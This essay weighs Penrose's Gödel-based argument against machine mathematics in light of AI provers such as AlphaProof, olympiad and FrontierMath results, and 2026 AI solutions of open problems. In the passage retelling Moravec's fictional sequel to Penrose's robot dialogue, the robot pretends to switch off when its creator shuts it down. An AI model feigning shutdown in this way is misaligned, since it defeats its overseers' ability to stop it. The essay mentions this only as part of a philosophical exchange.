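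Penrose makes this assumption in several places. In the 1990 summary, he suggested that consciousness is an advantage because it lets an animal make non-algorithmic judgements about how to behave. He argued that if even mathematical judgements are non-algorithmic, the same non-algorithmic ingredient could matter at least as much elsewhere. In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (1996), he allowed that a computer could do much of what the brain does, but made an exception for "the actions of consciousness".

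The assumption is still not quite enough, because mathematicians might use a non-computable ability to find proofs that a machine could find in some other way, just as Maudlin's super-mathematician and a Turing machine both arrive at "yes". In a passage from *Shadows of the Mind* quoted in Goodreads' *Shadows of the Mind Quotes*, Penrose thought it "quite probable" that people often use insight to get results that computation could also reach in principle. He suggested that computation without much insight might be too inefficient to work, and admitted that this is much harder to address than non-computability. The practical reading therefore also needs the claim that no feasible amount of search or learning can replace insight. Gödel's theorem cannot support that claim, because it concerns what can be proved at all, however long the search takes.

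Even if the special ability exists, it may matter little in ordinary mathematics. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, considered how far people and robots could each get by repeatedly adding Gödel sentences to their axioms. He found it implausible that human thought depends strongly on this process, except in the branch of logic that studies computability. A number theorist can have a long career without ever needing the consistency of ZFC as an extra axiom. If people outdo machines only at adding Gödel sentences, machines could equal them at nearly everything else.

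Still, experience can count against only the practical reading. If machines solve problems that mathematicians agree required insight, either those problems did not require a non-computable ability or machines have found another way to solve them.

### The understanding reading

On the understanding reading, machines may match every human result but do not understand what they have done. This is position B applied to mathematics, and the best-known argument for it is Searle's Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book that lets him give good answers to questions written in Chinese. He still doesn't understand the language, and he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Similarly, someone could run a theorem-proving program by hand and produce a correct proof of a theorem they could not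 explain.

Penrose's writings support part of this reading. He wrote in 2012 that applying the word "understanding" to something with no awareness of the matter would be a misuse of the word. But he also thinks understanding changes what a creature can do. He called Searle's position tenable but unhelpful, since it does not explain why brains produce consciousness and computers do not.

A defender who adopts the understanding reading after machines succeed has therefore moved from C to B. The new position may be correct, but behaviour can no longer count as evidence for or against it, and the defender has given up the difference in behaviour that was supposed to show that new physics is needed.

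### The abilities Penrose singles out

Penrose also names particular things that people can do and algorithms supposedly cannot, such as seeing that a Gödel sentence is true. In the 1990 summary he says that we see this by using our understanding of what the symbols mean, and in *The Emperor's New Mind* he claims that in doing so we "reveal the very nonalgorithmic nature of the 'seeing' process itself". David Chalmers replied, in a commentary printed next to Butterfield's *An undefended flank*, that we see it only because we have a built-in faith that our mathematical systems are consistent, and that it would not be difficult in principle to build the same faith into a machine. Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent machine from proving its own Gödel sentence, but not those of many weaker systems.

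Another ability is seeing that a computation never stops. For example, a program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run forever. Running it can't show this, but anyone who understands the question can see it. The halting argument is meant to show that no reliable algorithm can fully match this ability. Penrose makes a similar claim about polynomial equations, since no algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. He says that if we know a procedure never gives wrong answers, we can write down an equation that the procedure can't settle but that we know has no solutions. Both arguments require the person to know already that the procedure is reliable.

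The ability to recognize that one's own methods are sound is therefore more basic than the other two. Penrose thinks doing mathematics already involves this ability, since the whole point of a proof is to produce belief. Once mathematicians trust a system, they can accept a stronger one by adding a reflection principle, a new axiom that the first system is consistent or sound. Penrose describes this as a never-ending capacity to "stand back" and think about whatever one was using before. His example is Goodstein's theorem, which people can see is true by going beyond Peano arithmetic. On his view, a machine should be limited to the axioms it started with unless people give it new ones.

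Tilings are closer to ordinary mathematics. No algorithm can decide, for every finite set of polygons, whether copies of them can cover the whole plane without gaps or overlaps, and Penrose called this perhaps the most striking example of non-algorithmic mathematics. If a set of shapes made of equal squares and placed on a grid cannot cover the plane, it already fails on some finite region, so a program that tries larger and larger regions will eventually detect the failure. "These shapes cover the plane" is therefore a statement that a program never halts. If every set that covers the plane could do so in a repeating pattern, a second program could search for the repeating block, and the two searches together would settle every case. But some sets cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat, including pairs of polygons that Penrose discovered. One can show that his pairs cover the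 plane by cutting a patch into smaller tiles of the same shapes, enlarging it, and repeating the process. Settling such a case takes an idea of this kind, and Penrose's view implies that no single algorithm could supply all the ideas.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a chess position in which Black has far more pieces, but a wall of white pawns keeps them out. White can draw by moving the king behind the wall. Deep Thought, one of the strongest chess computers of its time, captured a rook with a pawn, which opened the wall and lost the game. Penrose took this to show that it had calculated without understanding. A later puzzle of his uses the same idea. According to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness*, people solve it quickly by noticing that Black can move only the bishops. White only has to leave the rooks alone, keep one advanced pawn where it is, and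 move the king around, mainly on white squares.

A chess position is finite, so a large enough calculation settles it, and the puzzle can illustrate only the practical reading or the understanding reading. The people who set the puzzle moved from the practical reading to the understanding reading. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes them as saying that chess programs had played correctly and drawn, but still did not "understand" the position.

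The last ability is sudden inspiration. Penrose discusses Henri Poincaré, who reported that the solution to a problem about a family of functions came to him as he stepped onto a bus, and Mozart, who supposedly could take in a whole composition at once. Penrose grants that the unconscious mind may produce such ideas, but he thinks consciousness judges which of them are good, often by surveying an entire subject in what feels like an instant. He thinks beauty guides this judgement, and says in *The Emperor's New Mind* that a beautiful idea is much more likely to be correct than an ugly one. His view implies that machines doing research might generate plenty of ideas but would be poor at telling which ones are worth pursuing.

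The evidence for this prediction is the experience of grasping a complex thought "in a flash", which the philosopher Butterfield treats as a second argument, separate from the one based on Gödel. In his commentary, Chalmers calls it an argument from introspection and points out that it lacks a premise, since thinking could be algorithmic at a level below awareness. In a neural network, for example, simple units do arithmetic and none of them represents a mathematical idea. Chalmers conceded in 1990 that such networks had not yet had much success with the kind of extended reasoning that mathematics needs.

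### The robot that knew it was never wrong

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose dramatised his case as a conversation between a man, Albert Imperator, and an advanced robot he created, the Mathematically Justified Cybersystem. The robot belongs to a society of robots, SMIRC, that certifies mathematical proofs, and it is certain that SMIRC never makes a mistake. Albert knows the procedures that produced the robots, and the robot easily absorbs them. They discuss SMIRC's Gödel sentence, which amounts to "SMIRC's algorithm cannot certify this statement". If SMIRC never makes mistakes, the sentence is true, and Albert can see this, but SMIRC can never certify it. The robot becomes unhinged and declares itself a messenger of God, and Albert switches it off with a secret control.

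Maudlin read this as a story about a computer failing a Turing test. Penrose replied that it is a proof by contradiction. He assumes that AI research can produce a robot that does mathematics intelligently, derives an absurdity, and rejects the assumption. He therefore predicts that nobody will build such a robot by computational means, not that someone will build one that goes mad. In one of his plainest practical predictions, he also said he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" of the robot in the story.

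The trap depends on the robot's certainty that SMIRC is infallible. A robot that admitted SMIRC might have made undetected mistakes would not have to conclude that the sentence is true. Penrose said he left his arguments about error out of the dialogue because they were complicated and because humility would not have suited the robot's arrogant character.

The roboticist Hans Moravec answered with a sequel, *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), in which the robot has only pretended to shut down and Albert turns out to be Penrose in a mask. The robot explains that it can assert the troublesome sentence as easily as Penrose can, by running its own proof-checking system, separate from SMIRC's. It then offers Penrose the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence," which the robot can accept but Penrose cannot without making a mistake. Penrose called such formulations a travesty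 of his argument, because they resemble the liar paradox and because his argument concerned the shared methods of mathematicians, not one person's beliefs. The robot's point about its separate proof-checking system does not depend on that sentence, however. It shows that Albert's advantage over SMIRC comes from being outside SMIRC, as another machine can also be.

Through his robot, Moravec also suggests that human intuition is a powerful but fallible guide to what is worth trying to prove, much like the diagrams in a program Herbert Gelernter wrote in the 1950s to prove theorems in Euclidean geometry. Before trying to prove a statement, the program tested it numerically on a diagram, and gave up if the measurements disagreed. Rounding errors sometimes made equal lengths come out unequal, so the diagrams could contradict each other, but using them still made the program much better at finding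 proofs.

McCarthy replies that constructing a Gödel sentence is mechanical, so a robot can do it for its own system or for the system of whoever it is arguing with. He thinks Penrose feels superior to the robot partly because Penrose denies it two kinds of reasoning that he uses himself. The first is reasoning about theories in general, since Penrose's machines only reason inside one theory. The second is drawing provisional conclusions that later evidence can overturn, such as accepting the simplest explanation for now. McCarthy thinks mathematicians came to accept the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, through informal reasoning of this second kind, and he sees no reason why a program could not do the same.

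McCarthy gives the example of a robot that wants to establish that it does not know someone's telephone number and cannot work it out. Inconsistent beliefs would imply every possible answer, so the robot has to assume that its beliefs are consistent, which by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove from those beliefs alone. McCarthy's solution is to let it conclude that, if its beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them. On this account, a robot only needs to assume its own consistency, whereas Penrose's robot claimed certainty.

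### Why Penrose expects the gap to last

Penrose bases his view that better programs will never close the gap on a proposal about physics. In quantum theory, an undisturbed system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, and it changes according to an equation that Penrose regards as essentially computable. When someone measures the system, only one of the states remains, and the standard theory treats the choice as random. Penrose thinks that this collapse is a real physical event that happens by itself after about ħ/E_G, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E_G is a gravitational energy that depends on how differently the superposed states distribute their mass. He conjectures that an undiscovered theory determines which state remains, and that no algorithm can reproduce the choice. With Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that microtubules, tiny protein tubes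 inside neurons, protect superpositions long enough for this collapse to occur, and that the outcomes adjust connections between neurons over large areas of the brain. In his view, neither faster chips nor ordinary quantum computers would reproduce this process. A device that used the new physics might be intelligent, but Penrose would not call it a computer. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* reports that most scientists regard quantum mechanics as irrelevant to understanding the brain, and Penrose acknowledges that, according to standard calculations on simplified models of cells, nothing like the required quantum states should survive at body temperature.

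## How do AI systems find proofs, and how well do they do in competitions?

The AI systems that win mathematics competitions run on ordinary digital chips and use none of the new physics that Penrose thinks insight depends on. They find proofs in two main ways. Some write a proof in ordinary prose, as a student would in an exam. Others write it in a formal language using a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step.

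### Proofs in prose

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it on enormous amounts of text, including textbooks, research papers and code. At this stage the model can imitate the style of a proof, but it often includes a step that doesn't follow, because its training rewarded plausible text whether or not the argument was correct.

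Developers then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error:

1. The model writes many different attempts at a problem.
2. A program or another model scores each attempt.
3. The training software adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make text like the best attempts more likely.
4. The process repeats with new problems.

Models trained this way write out their working at length before they answer. They try an approach, check it, and drop it if it fails. *Search, Reason or Recombine?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, calls this self-checking "emergent", meaning it develops during training without anyone programming it as a separate step.

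Proofs are difficult to score because they can take many correct forms. A program can compare a numerical answer with the right one, but a person or a model has to read a proof. *MaxProof*, the Chinese AI company MiniMax's account of its own prover, describes training with a "generative verifier", a second model that writes an assessment of a proof. The company also trained its model to repair flawed proofs. For a new problem, the system runs an evolutionary search: it produces many candidate proofs, grades them, revises the promising ones and repeats. MiniMax reports that its M3 model passed the human gold-medal threshold on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the 2026 USA olympiad.

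The verifier makes mistakes too, so training can reward a proof with a gap that the verifier missed. Human graders can catch such gaps, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, calls checking research proofs written in prose "extremely labor intensive".

### Proofs in Lean

AI provers that use a proof assistant don't need a grader. The best-documented of these is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). It works in a proof assistant called Lean. At each point in a proof, Lean displays the available facts and the goals that remain. The user enters a tactic, a short command that carries out one step, and Lean either rejects it or displays the new goals. When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

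Suppose the goal is to prove that for every whole number n there is a larger prime. One tactic that the paper uses as an illustration defines p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 other than 1, where n! means 1 × 2 × ... × n. It remains to show that p is prime and larger than n. The smallest such factor of a number is always prime. If p were n or less, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore also 1, which is impossible. These steps are routine once someone has thought of n! + 1. Lean can check them all but cannot propose n! + 1, so AlphaProof uses a neural network with 3 billion parameters to propose tactics like this one.

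For any position in a proof, the network produces a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. A search program uses both to explore a tree of possible proofs. Starting from the original statement, it repeatedly chooses the tactic with the highest value of

γ^(T−1) + c · p · √N / (n + 1).

Here T is the estimated number of steps remaining after the tactic, and γ is a constant below 1, so the first term is larger when the end of the proof seems near. In the second term, p is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, N is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from this position, n is the number of times it has tried this one, and c controls how much the search explores. The second term is therefore larger for tactics that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, it gets tactics from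 the network, runs them in Lean, discards those that fail, and updates its estimates along the path. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest, since the proof needs all of them.

The team first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 examples of tactics from proofs that people had written in Lean. These provided far too few problems for reinforcement learning, so the team used a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with many translations of each. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could practise trying to prove or disprove.

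During reinforcement learning, each tactic lowered a proof's score by one point, so short proofs scored better than long ones. The network learned only from proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted. The system chose problems that were neither too hard to solve nor already easy, and allowed more search on a problem after each failed attempt. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips).

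For each of the hardest problems, Gemini produced hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalisations, possible intermediate results and analogous problems. AlphaProof then trained further on these variants and the original problem until it found a proof or ran out of time. Hubert and colleagues compare this to the advice in George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, a classic guide to mathematical problem-solving, which also recommends working on related problems.

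The table shows the percentage of problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computing power per problem. The olympiad set contains 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and the Putnam set contains 189 problems from the main North American contest for undergraduates.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad set | Putnam set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
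| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The first 360-fold increase in computing added only about ten percentage points on the olympiad set. Training made more difference. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 rounds of search, a level earlier versions could not reach even with far more. This matters for the practical reading of the thesis, because Penrose suggested that computation without much insight might be too inefficient to work. AlphaProof became more efficient by learning, through computation, which steps were worth trying.

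*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) states that AlphaProof's proofs are as reliable as the mathematical axioms behind them. This is true of them as proofs of the Lean statement, but Lean cannot check whether that statement expresses the original problem. When experts examined translations of 50 representative IMO problems, they found that the translation system had succeeded on its first attempt for only 60% of them.

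### Teams of agents

By 2026, many provers combined the two methods. In a typical arrangement, one agent (a model that can use software tools and work through many steps) sketches a proof in prose and divides it into lemmas, or intermediate results. Other agents try to prove each lemma in Lean, using the error messages to revise their attempts. If a lemma turns out to be false or too hard, the first agent changes the plan. Prose lets the agents consider a whole strategy before working out the details, and Lean catches errors that another language model might miss.

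*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) surveys several such systems. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, adds prose reasoning to a tree search in Lean and performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO. Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to use tools, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition. AxiomProver and the openly available Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent also worked with two human experts to write a Lean proof of the Brascamp-Lieb theorem, an important result about integrals.

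### The olympiad record, 2024 to 2026

The IMO is the leading mathematics competition for school students. Contestants get three problems in each of two sessions, which last four and a half hours each. Every problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42, and graders award points for complete and rigorous proofs.

At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one point below gold. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the solutions by the official rules and gave all four full marks.

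AlphaProof worked under easier conditions than the students, because experts translated the problems into Lean by hand and it spent two to three days computing each solution. Some problems required finding an answer before proving it. One asked for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + ... + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. Gemini guessed 500 answers to each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each guess. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to this problem but only 7% of the wrong answers to the hardest problem.

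A year later, Google's entry read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs in prose within the students' time limit. It scored 35, enough for gold. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and said graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow" (Dawn, 2025). OpenAI also announced a score of 35, but had three former IMO medallists grade its proofs instead of the official graders. Both systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, a combinatorics problem about placing rectangular tiles on a grid. According to The Express Tribune, 67 of the 630 students reached gold level. Dolinar also cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped (Himalaya Times, 2025).

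In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced that their AI systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned all human intervention and that the IMO organisers graded the solutions. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's model was the lightest of the three in its family. An American investor, Deedy Das, then gave the problems to four other models and reported the full 42 points for each. His test is weaker evidence because nobody supervised it and solutions could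 already have been online.

Combinatorics is one of the IMO's four subjects, so a full score leaves no gap there at this level. Until 2026, someone defending the practical reading could have pointed to such a gap. AlphaProof had solved about three-quarters of past IMO problems in number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, where problems often need an unexpected idea and there is less standard theory to use.

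### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark uses harder questions, and its most difficult section is Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model had scored 6.3% on Tier 4 and most leading models had scored zero. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, a score of 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

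The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed another 7. A model that answers a faulty question correctly may get no credit, so the early scores were probably too low, but not by enough to explain the improvement. The model that scored 6.3% solved 3 of the 48 private problems. Even if all 19 faulty problems were private and it had failed every one, it would have solved only about 10% of the rest.

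FrontierMath problems require final answers, which a program can check, rather than proofs. A model can sometimes produce the right formula by calculating small cases and extending the pattern, without working out why the formula holds. Olympiad problems are easier, but results on them are better evidence of the ability to prove things.

### Known tricks, leaked answers and unequal budgets

Olympiad problems use a limited body of mathematics, and students train for them by learning recurring techniques. A model that has read thousands of solutions might solve a new problem only by matching it to a familiar trick. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* is by a mathematician who failed to make the US team at school but became a tenured professor, so success in contests and in research are clearly different. Hubert and colleagues accept part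 of the objection, saying that competition problems stay within a "known fixed library" of concepts, whereas research also involves creating new ones.

But students know the tricks too, and hardly any of them get full marks. Choosing the right technique and adapting it is a large part of what people mean by insight in these contests. If that counts as insight in a student, a defender of the practical reading needs another reason to discount it in a machine. The stronger response is to test machines on problems without a familiar solution. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported in June that the best model had solved only 6 of 10 previously unseen problems in the First Proof test, falling short of top mathematicians. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came five months later, so that result no longer describes the limits of AI.

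Leaked answers are less of a concern for the IMO because its problems are new every year. The AlphaProof team stopped its main training and finalized the system's settings before the 2024 problems came out. For tests on older problems, the team removed close matches from its reinforcement learning data, but acknowledged that the original web text might have included ordinary-language discussions of some solutions.

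OpenAI's models may have benefited from leaked solutions on FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If the models had relied on leaked solutions, they should have done worse on the withheld problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the withheld problems and 25% of the ones OpenAI could see. The difference was not statistically significant, but a leak would have produced the opposite pattern. Of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in at least one of two runs, five were in the withheld set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Models can also find and use published work, much as a researcher might, and one of GPT-5.4 Pro's solutions drew on a 2011 preprint.

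Differences in computing budgets make it hard to compare machines with people, or even with each other. AlphaProof's largest budget was 500 TPU-days per problem, and the companies at the 2025 IMO did not have to disclose how much computing they had used. To compare models on equal terms, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five of them the same 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, with $300 to spend on each. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). A system that does well on problems with known solutions can therefore fail on most open ones when its budget is modest.

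Cost is irrelevant under the strict reading of the thesis. The practical reading depends on whether enough computing to replace human insight is affordable. It evidently is at the IMO, since companies have paid for it, and the time needed fell from days to hours in one year.

### Where the provers stand under Gödel's theorem

Provers like AlphaProof combine a generator that proposes proof steps with a checker that accepts or rejects them. Gödel's theorem affects the generator and the checker differently.

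The generator is an algorithm with no guarantee of soundness. Many of its suggestions are wrong, as were most of Gemini's 500 guesses for each olympiad problem. Penrose's halting argument assumes a sound procedure, so it does not apply to a generator like this. Unsoundness is the first way out of the argument, and Turing had this kind of fallible machine in mind in 1947.

The generator also illustrates the third way out (complexity). Penrose had answered that engineers would at least know how they had built their robot. The AlphaProof team knows how it built its network in great detail, down to the number of training steps, but it still has to run the network's suggestions through Lean to find out which are correct.

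AlphaProof certifies a statement only if Lean's checker accepts a proof of it that uses nothing beyond Lean's basic rules and three standard axioms. These rules and axioms form a fixed formal system. If that system is consistent, AlphaProof could never certify its Gödel sentence, however good the proof generator became. A mathematician who trusts Lean can accept that sentence, so Lucas's reply to the mechanist works against AlphaProof, and AlphaProof with this fixed checker can't serve as a complete model of what mathematicians can come to know.

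The limit comes from the rule that only Lean-checked proofs count. A language model writing in prose can state that Lean is consistent and conclude that Lean's Gödel sentence is true, using the same reasoning as the mathematician. That argument lacks the checker's guarantee, so a reader has to judge whether it is sound. Mathematicians are in the same position when they go beyond a formal system they trust.

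None of the failures in competitions came from Gödel's theorem. The organisers choose only problems with known proofs, which use ordinary mathematics that Lean's axioms easily cover. Lean would have accepted a correct proof of either of the two combinatorics problems that AlphaProof missed in 2024, but the generator did not find one.

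## Which open problems have AI systems solved, and how much was the machine's work?

Olympiad contestants know that every problem has a fairly short proof, but the statement in an open problem may be false, or its proof may need ideas that nobody has had yet. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled four open problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. People's contributions ranged from typing in the problem to choosing the approach, and this affects how strongly each result counts against the practical reading of the thesis.

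### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that points one unit apart are no longer adjacent. In a grid of whole-number points, (0, 0) is at distance √65 from (1, 8), (8, 1), (4, 7), (7, 4) and the 12 other points you get by changing their signs. Every point away from the edges likewise has 16 points at this distance. Dividing all distances by √65 puts these points one unit away and gives about 8n pairs. This works well because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Numbers with more such sums give more pairs, but they are larger and need larger grids. Erdős found the best compromise, which gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs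 for some constant c.

Because c/log log n shrinks towards 0, this count grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had refuted the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. The model was a general-purpose one with no special training for mathematics, and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Lijie Chen, a researcher at OpenAI, gave it the problem, and it produced the argument in one attempt. People then worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the explanation.

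The construction generalises Erdős's grid. Each grid point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some primes factor in this system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, both at distance √65 from zero. Each additional prime that splits like this doubles the number of choices. But small primes are limited in number, so the distance and the grid soon have to become very large.

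OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field is a system of numbers that extends the fractions, and its degree measures how much bigger it is. Adding i to the fractions gives a field of degree 2. In a field of degree 2f, a single ordinary prime can split into f pairs of factors, so the number of choices grows exponentially with f without requiring larger primes.

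Factorisation in these fields involves "ideals", which stand in for numbers, but some ideals do not correspond to any actual number. The proof therefore sorts the choices into classes and uses the largest class, which yields enough actual numbers if there are not too many classes. That requires fields of higher and higher degree whose discriminant, a measure of their complexity, does not grow too quickly, and in which the chosen primes still split. Algebraic number theorists have known since the 1960s, from work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, how to construct infinite towers of such fields.

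The suitable numbers in a field of degree 2f form a lattice, a regular pattern of points, in 2f-dimensional space. The last step projects the lattice points in a bounded region onto a plane. Two points are then exactly one unit apart if their difference is one of the special numbers built from the prime factors. As f increases, the number of points and the average number of points one unit away from each point both grow exponentially. That average is therefore at least a fixed positive power of the number of points, which contradicts the conjecture.

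Two of Chen's colleagues, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, checked the proof and asked outside experts to check it too. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). It needs only one splitting prime, 101, and gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. Sawin raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). One of his improvements was to let primes split only partly, which makes suitable fields much easier to find.

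### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thinks finding this counterexample required an unlikely combination of circumstances. In his view, a good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough about towers of fields to complete the counterexample.

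Will Sawin adds that the natural first attempt is discouraging. If you replace Erdős's number system with any other fixed field and let the primes grow, you get the same bound, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited degree. He considered letting the degree increase, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage here because they can explore such difficult approaches for longer.

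Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier to look for one. Nobody had a reason to do that. Her comment makes the result less impressive as a feat of ingenuity, but the model still carried out a search that the profession had failed to organise for 80 years.

Timothy Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he could more easily imagine a machine doing by trying many things and getting lucky. To compare difficulty more precisely, he suggests measuring a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The hints for this proof might be to look for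 a counterexample, to generalise the standard construction, and to let the degree of the fields increase while keeping the primes small. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a much longer list. Even so, he would have recommended the new result to a top journal without hesitation.

Arul Shankar, who read the model's written reasoning, reports that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. This does not look like blind luck, but nearly all the tools already existed. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck agreed that the model had not invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

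### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, treating a fluid as continuous and ignoring its molecules. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, counteracts this by smoothing the motion. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a reward of $1 million. The institute accepts a proof of any of four statements, two that flows always stay smooth (A and B) and two that they can break down (C and D).

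OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on September 8. In the proof, a smooth external force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and spins ever faster as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. The proof is difficult because several terms in the equations become enormous and must cancel almost exactly for the force to remain smooth.

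OpenAI staff did much more than enter the problem this time. They gave different versions of it to separate groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They also set easier problems. About 100 agents solved one in some 50 hours by finding a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect the most useful findings, and shared these between groups. Partway through, they switched to a better version of the model.

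The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

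The approach also built on human work. Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba, had developed a way to construct singularities from an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved flow. By 2023 they had used it on a version of the Euler equations, but adding up the layers made the external force too rough for the prize problem. The remaining task was to build a cascade with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

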